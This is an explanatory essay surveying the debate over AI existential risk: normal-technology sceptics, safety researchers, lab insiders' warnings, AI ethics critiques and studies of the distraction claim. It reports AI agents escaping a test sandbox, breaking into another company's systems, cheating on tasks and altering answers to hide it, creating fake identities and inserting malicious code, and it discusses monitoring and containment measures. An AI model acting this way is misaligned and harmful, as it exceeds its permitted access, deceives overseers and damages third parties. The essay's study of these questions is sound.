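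Engineers usually learn from accidents such as plane crashes and make the next design safer. Grey and Segerie point out that they can't do this if an accident leaves nobody able to correct it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, raises a similar concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expects that if people build it without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

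A researcher can think each of the four parts of this argument is more likely than not and still expect humanity to survive. If each part has a 60 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the parts before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. Several prominent researchers give similar figures, though few explain how they reached them.

For years the evidence about loss of control came mostly from theory and small experiments. Then in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, two models escaped their sealed environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an article from the University of Sydney. Benton writes that hundreds of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part. Researchers later discovered the agents had built their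 own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, Bengio made these incidents central to his case. He said the agents had escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. The incidents are strong evidence that training can leave systems ready to do things their developers forbid, and that ordinary containment can fail. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because breaking rules to do better on a test does not require any ambition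 beyond the test, and because people found out what had happened and were able to respond.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a rival view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human direction. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that this leads to a loss of control.

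Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Many safety researchers assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in that approach, but they think people can limit how much power AI systems get. Most of their other arguments explain why they expect those limits to hold.

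One reason is that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for an early warning. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where errors can kill people.

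Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption helps filter out unsafe systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. They think the famous thought experiment in which an AI consumes the world's resources to make paperclips overlooks these earlier tests.

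For systems that pass, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on methods that engineers already use on other dangerous machinery. Auditors can examine a system before and after release. Monitoring can alert people when it behaves oddly, and circuit breakers can stop it automatically. The security principle of "least privilege" limits a program's access to what its task requires. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers have an advantage over a deceptive system because they can inspect its internal workings, and better AI also helps them detect deception.

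Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the concern that competition will push AI companies to neglect safety. They point out that companies in the garment, steamboat, mining and aviation industries all cut corners on safety until regulation held them responsible for the consequences. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counter-example. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so neither customers nor regulators punished those companies in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover cases like the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

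Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. They put it in the same class as the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement today could reveal what leaders will do in ten years' time.

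LeCun's objection is more about the machines themselves. He believes large language models, the basis of today's leading systems, are the wrong route to human-level AI. According to The Decoder, he has called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In their view, people and other social animals have that drive because evolution favoured it, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.

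The two positions depend on different facts. If language models turned out to be enough for human-level AI, LeCun would have been wrong about a central part of his argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would still hold. In a later guide to "AI as Normal Technology", they found it strange that people had become more receptive to the thesis after a disappointing OpenAI release, because it had never depended on models being weak.

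### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

Safety researchers reply to LeCun and Zador that instrumental convergence does not require an evolved drive, because a system could seek access and resources as a means of finishing its task. The July escape fits this argument well. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while pursuing a different goal, although nobody had built a desire to attack it into them.

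The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is adequate without alignment, and that labelling a risk speculative justifies giving it low priority. The asteroid example fits poorly with the last claim, because astronomers were uncertain in just the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and a 2 per cent chance was enough to make them observe it more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also want research to reduce the uncertainty, so the disagreement is over how much to do before the results are in.

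Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment in society and much less from its development, but events have exposed a gap in their argument from slow adoption. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, for work by agents and for producing data, although the company had no plans to sell it. Hospitals and banks may take decades to trust such systems, but their caution would not slow the self-improvement that Benton fears. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI company is also an organisation and can audit and restrict what it runs. That is true, but the July escape shows that one of the best-funded AI companies had not restricted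 its models well enough.

The filter worked in part. The escape happened during a test, where Narayanan and Kapoor would want a fault to appear, though the test did real damage to another company. They predicted that bad behaviour would lead to shutdown and redesign. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, Fortune (2026) reported. In August OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the start of September OpenAI was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest hacking abilities reserved at first for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead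 of IPOs* (2026). The few weeks' delay and the restrictions went further than the pessimists might have expected, but fell well short of the redesign Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but rejects their inference that AI will therefore continue to resemble earlier technologies.

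Some claims on the other side also go further than the evidence supports. Altman responded to the summer's events by saying that the singularity had begun. The University of Sydney article cites the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly, faster than people can predict or control. Breaking out of a test environment does not show that a model can do either.

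Some of the sceptics' claims about capability can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would dramatically surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. They predicted it would not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events, where they think chance sets a limit that trained people have almost reached. Both predictions support their case for control, because control is easier if AI systems are not much more capable than people working with AI. If AI gained a clear and lasting lead over teams of trained forecasters, their case would be weaker.

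According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, AI became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. It has since made new contributions to theoretical physics. These advances, along with models that can break into another company's systems, make it hard to dismiss worries about the power of current AI as a delusion, as LeCun did. Mathematics does, however, have the feature that Narayanan and Kapoor associate with rapid progress, since a machine can easily check an answer and a mistake hurts nobody. LeCun may also still be right that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI.

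The sceptics have better evidence on adoption, though it is older. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures cover the whole economy before the agents of 2026, and Anthropic's own programmers have adopted AI much faster. By late 2026 it was no longer plausible to dismiss loss of control on the grounds that AI systems were too weak. The stronger sceptical argument is about institutions, and its least tested claim is that AI companies can control the systems they use themselves.

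### Who has warned, and what they said

The one-sentence statement of 2023 showed how far concern about extinction had spread among leading figures. According to the Center for AI Safety, its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, people who had written standard AI textbooks, and professors at Chinese universities. No leader from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had signed when the statement came out. The statement called the risk a priority but gave no probability and described no mechanism, so people could honestly sign it whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

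In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. These safety specialists gave a median probability of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. On similar questions, the medians among AI researchers at large were 5 to 10 per cent.

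The 25 per cent figure is an imprecise measure of concern about AI, because the question did not mention AI and at least one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. When asked where their community should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. The group leaned slightly towards devoting less to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. Respondents also disagreed about how well work on alignment was going.

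In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people inside the AI companies began to speak publicly. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked at both companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

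Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In a video testimony, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance and called that "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post). A senior Pentagon official rejected the warnings, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

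These similar-sounding figures cover different things. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, but the reports of Nanda's estimate and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent give no time frame. Amodei's often quoted 25 per cent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

In October Bengio went further than most of the insiders and asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not bear to think his life's work might do harm. According to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists days later in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI breaches.

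The companies did not deny the danger. In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman quickly agreed. Both companies released new models that month, though OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot". He also thought they exaggerated how much of the problem was coordination. If he is right, each company could choose to slow down on its own, and competition explains less of their behaviour than they and many of their critics say.

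By late November, the doubts extended to whole generations of models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. It also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which contradicts any argument that only public deployment is dangerous.

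### What insiders' opinions are worth

Employees of these companies have watched unreleased systems work and fail, so their opinions on how capable the next models are, and how often they break rules in testing, deserve more weight than those of a professor who has seen only public versions. Their access does not help them judge other parts of the argument for alarm, such as how quickly regulators will respond or how cautious hospitals will be. Much of the case for AI as a normal technology depends on such questions.

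It is also unclear how many insiders share these fears. Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned, but this was one safety researcher's impression. Mills's two dozen sources were too few to establish what "many" means in companies that employ thousands. Hubinger, Marks, Nanda and Benton all chose to work on safety, and people who fear AI are more likely to make that choice. This objection applies less to Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. Selection can also reduce the share of insiders who are worried, since the most frightened people may resign or never apply. Those who stay have a motive to believe that their work is acceptable, as Bengio says he did.

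An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how strongly self-selection can shape a result. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and a physicist then responded with counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after. Their median probability for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI development went largely unimpeded, was already 50 per cent before the talk and rose to 70 per cent afterwards. Before the talk, 93 per cent also agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical even of their own university. Among the ten respondents who called themselves experts, two lowered their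 estimates and none raised them, unlike the rest of the group, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton had all worked on safety at the same company and were responding to the same resignation, so their warnings that week are not independent pieces of evidence. Lichtenberg describes how beliefs can spread in a cascade, in which each repetition makes a claim seem more plausible even if no one has learned anything new. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post are not evidence that he is right or wrong.

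Some people suspected Anthropic of "fear marketing" in the weeks before a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, because warning that a product is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. But the company had an equally strong interest in reassuring investors, customers and governments that its models were safe. Reuters reported that it planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks". This is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Hubinger's remark that his employer had no plan for superintelligence is harder to explain as marketing, as is Coxon's resignation two months before he would have received his shares. Both men probably meant what they said, but that does not show they were right.

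An anonymous survey of randomly chosen technical staff, with a published response rate, would be better evidence than any number of further testimonies. It should ask separately what respondents have seen in unreleased models and what they expect to follow from it, because they know more than everyone else only about the first.

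## AI ethics researchers: present harms and concentrated power

Many AI ethics researchers think the debate over AI risk should start with present harms rather than loss of control. They say companies and governments already use AI in ways that discriminate, intrude on privacy, exploit workers and spread falsehoods, while a handful of firms grow richer and more powerful. They argue that speculating about future systems makes these problems worse, because it draws attention away from the people AI is hurting today and treats the firms that build AI as the authorities on its dangers.

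AI ethics researchers argue that AI is already causing harm and that a focus on future risks draws attention away from it. Researchers have documented the harms in detail. The effect on attention is much harder to establish, and most of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is about that effect.

### The reply to the pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). It argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they had good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks. More than 30,000 people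 signed, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023).

In support, the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. The title describes such a model as a machine that strings together likely words without understanding them. Four of the paper's authors replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They also said the letter ignored three harms. Companies, they wrote, were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enriched a few. Synthetic media were reproducing old forms of oppression and polluting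 the information people rely on. Power was gathering in few hands, which deepened inequality.

The charge that the letter ignored all three is slightly unfair, since the watermarks they endorsed were meant to address synthetic media. Their complaint about labour and data is stronger. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

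Gebru and colleagues also objected to calling software a mind. They argued that such language encourages people to trust what a chatbot tells them and to blame the product for what its maker did. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, for instance, saying "the AI made it up" blames the software, although a company released it knowing that it produces false statements.

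They therefore wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, tell people when media is synthetic, and take responsibility for what their products produce. A government could adopt all of these proposals without deciding whether machines will ever become more intelligent than people.

Gebru and colleagues agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decisions, but they did not want to leave those decisions to academics either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money. That criticism applies to many of the researchers who answer surveys about AI risk. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. They also rejected the idea that society can only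 choose how fast to develop ever larger systems. They wanted to change the direction of development and who sets it, whereas a pause changes its speed.

The statement is less convincing where it attributes concern about extinction to longtermism, which Bristow and colleagues loosely define as the view that people alive in the far future count as much as people alive today. Many safety researchers hold this view, but their fears no longer depend on it. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 at more than 10 per cent, which should worry even people who care only about those alive today.

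### How the position stands now

Others soon made the same complaint. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and then criticises both sides. It argues that neither predictions of doom nor the usual lists of immediate harms describe what AI does to poorer countries, and points to Kenya, which suffered misinformation campaigns before large language models arrived. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a paper from November 2025, still describes "sustained critique" of dramatic AI narratives for hiding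 political motives and distracting from current harms.

Some parts of this position have held up better than others. Gebru and colleagues called powerful digital minds "imaginary", and Bristow and colleagues record that safety researchers resented hearing language models dismissed as "spicy autocorrect". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, which makes it hard to maintain that talk of dangerous capabilities is mostly hype. However, the escape did not show that the models have minds, and it fits the ethicists' point about accountability, since OpenAI built the models, set the test and failed to contain them.

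The warning about concentrated power has held up better. More capable AI gives its owners more power, so this concern grows as the technology improves. Some safety researchers now share a similar concern. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems. Most of the specialists surveyed at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. A seizure of power is more abrupt than the steady enrichment of a few companies, but ethics and safety researchers both object to unaccountable control of a powerful technology.

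Nobody appears to have surveyed AI ethics researchers as a group, so we cannot say what share of them agrees with Gebru and colleagues, or what chance of extinction a typical ethicist would give. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that scholars have begun to map the AI safety community but have not done the same for AI ethics. The available evidence consists of public statements, a large body of publications, and general surveys that include some ethicists but do not report their answers separately. The ethicists who make public statements may not be typical, as with the safety researchers who spoke out in 2026.

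### What the publications show

The two largest studies of publications reach rather different conclusions. Roytburg and Miller emphasise how rarely the two fields work together, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh emphasise how often they study the same problems.

To sort their papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, matching these terms identified 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but it also wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the non-safety papers as safety and 56 per cent of the non-ethics papers as ethics. Because of these errors, they used a language model to classify each paper by its main topic, which cut 11,831 candidates to 6,442. Two people who checked 120 of the model's classifications agreed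 with them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Each remaining paper's score was its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 were classed as purely safety, those that scored 0 as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers, or 9.5 per cent of the total. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper can count as mixed just because it mentions testing a method.

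Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same community. The share was 83 per cent among authors with at least two papers. It would be about 50 per cent if two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random.

Some of that gap results from how authors were labelled. The labels are based on the same papers that link the authors, so two people who have only ever written together always get the same label. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a paper, because it would make at least one of them mixed. Every link between the two fields must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in agreement, so the check makes the divide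 look more remarkable than it is. The two fields are probably separate, though less sharply than the 83 per cent figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller's other headline figure is even less informative about the divide. They write in their summary that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results, however, are for authors rather than papers, and show that the best connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people would connect this network however it was divided, so nearly all of the concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics.

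The lengths of those chains suggest a modest separation. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are thus slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, which is a reason to be wary of treating them as a single camp.

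Even if AI ethicists and safety researchers never published together, that would not show that they disagree. Heart specialists and cancer specialists seldom publish together, but this doesn't mean that either group doubts the other's disease is serious. Someone would have to ask ethicists and safety researchers what they believe to find out whether their views conflict.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. One of them read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies. Ethics papers concentrated on discrimination, above all on bias in automated decisions. Safety papers concentrated on systems that developers had specified or tested badly. Some subjects appeared almost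 entirely in one group, such as algorithmic management of workers in ethics and self-improving AI in safety, but seven kinds of risk appeared in both.

| Shared concern | Main interest in ethics papers | Main interest in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Inspecting a model's workings to monitor and control it |
| Poor benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and uncontrolled abilities |
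| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed training data | Origin, copyright and abusive content | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Conditions that change after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |

A law that required companies to document their training data would serve both ethics and safety researchers. But ethics researchers often want an explanation so that someone can be held responsible after a failure, whereas safety researchers want to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also frequently involve the people a system affects in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

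Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of the two fields is growing more alike, mainly because safety papers are moving towards ethics. They warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all scientific prose sound similar. Many of the safety papers in their sample come from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the ethics papers come from academic conferences, so some of the contrast may be between company and university research. Neither separate authorship nor a shared topic proves whether researchers agree, since two people who both study weak governance can want opposite laws.

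### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction claim into steps. According to the claim, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

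Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any step of the distraction claim. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives have long influenced policy heavily, and in industries such as tobacco they used that influence to play down risks. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

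These are good replies to the strongest versions of the claim. They show that attention to present harms continued, but not how much there would have been without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but they are not neutral in this dispute.

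Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

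Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The one sign of a reduction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

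This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers less concerned about bias or job losses. But reading five headlines once can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying, and participants could give every danger a high score, whereas institutions have to choose. If a parliamentary committee has twelve days for hearings on AI and spends five of them on loss of control, it has five fewer days to examine discrimination in hiring, even if its members care about it as much as ever. A foundation with a fixed budget or a regulator with twenty technical staff faces the same constraint.

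Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, also treats the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators as open questions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

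The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on safety, points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that more attention to safety necessarily means less for ethics only if total attention is fixed. If ethics has 60 of 100 units of attention and safety takes 20 more, ethics drops to 40. But if alarm about extinction raises the total to 160, ethics could receive half of that, or 80. Häggström cites an analysis suggesting that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters of 2023. However, ChatGPT was drawing interest to every aspect of AI at the time, so the letters may have had little to do with it.

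The claim about public opinion looks wrong, and the claim about institutions remains unproved because no one has properly tested it. A proper test would compare how grants, staff and hearing time changed after a surge of concern about extinction in places where the surge was large and in places where it was small.

The ethicists' point about authority does not depend on whether the danger of extinction is real, because a company that is right about a threat can still use it to win influence it should not have. Bristow and colleagues list ways in which companies can benefit from talk of extinction: it makes their products sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

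### Attempts at reconciliation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that present harms and existential catastrophe are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she uses "decisive" for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system suddenly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much harm but the total can.

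In her account, a disturbance spreads through connected systems, grows as these systems feed back on one another, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In her example, set in 2040, fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, citizens resist, and governments tighten control again. Society might manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve.

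The early stages are plausible because they extend things that already happen. The last stage is much less certain. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and economic collapse, and Kasirzadeh's model allows for partial recoveries along the way. She describes how a permanent collapse could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. Her argument therefore makes a better case for severe and lasting damage than for extinction.

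If she is right, people who fight misinformation or mass surveillance are also reducing existential risk, and the two fields compete less than their researchers suppose. Safety researchers have begun to take up the idea, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that accumulating systemic risks were among the more common topics in the safety papers they reviewed. Some ethicists may find this an odd reason to value their work, because they think a wrongly rejected job applicant matters in her own right, whether or not her case contributes to the collapse of civilisation.

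Häggström proposes that ethicists and safety researchers ally against the accelerationists, who regard excessive caution and regulation as the main threat to a good future with AI. He finds that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists, while safety researchers seldom object to ethics research itself. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton called superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later quoted Hinton's comparison but left out what he added.

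He also challenges ethicists who call the risk of extinction negligible to explain where the argument for it fails, which he says they rarely do. This is a fair demand, but his explanations for their silence are weaker. He suggests that mocking science fiction has made them scornful, or that a politics centred on privilege leaves little room for a danger that threatens everyone equally. Even if this were true of some of them, it would have no bearing on whether they are right about the risk.

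Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because both movements grew out of the same futurist ideas and both may eventually want superintelligence. Häggström rejects this grouping but concedes that it has some basis, since the heads of the leading AI companies sign warnings about extinction and then race to build more powerful systems.

Bristow and colleagues doubt that there are two sides to reconcile. They describe "Ethics" and "Alignment" as stereotypes that ignore disagreement within each group and leave out many others, from open-source developers to people in poorer countries. But they think two differences are real. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethicists consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number,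 including future generations, while ethicists give priority to those who are worst off now. Evidence could narrow the first difference, and the incidents of 2026 may already have done so, but experiments can't settle the second.

Bristow and colleagues recommend making separate teams within one institution responsible for different risks, testing disputed claims where possible, and having researchers say publicly when they agree with the other side. Some ethicists first want an acknowledgement that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

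Safety researchers could easily accept that, but agreeing with the ethicists on laws would be harder. Both groups could support outside audits, disclosure of training data and liability for harm. A strict licensing system that limited frontier AI to a few closely supervised companies might appeal to someone worried about loss of control, but it would entrench the firms whose power the ethicists want to reduce.

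## Economists: growth near trend, with a risk of upheaval

Economists have tried to quantify one of the ethicists' main fears, that AI will enrich its owners at workers' expense. Those who gave detailed forecasts in the winter of 2025–26 expected AI to raise growth slightly and to make wealth somewhat less equal by 2050. They were far less certain about what would happen if AI outperformed people at most kinds of work. In some economic models of that case, growth is faster than any large economy has ever sustained.

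### How the models differ

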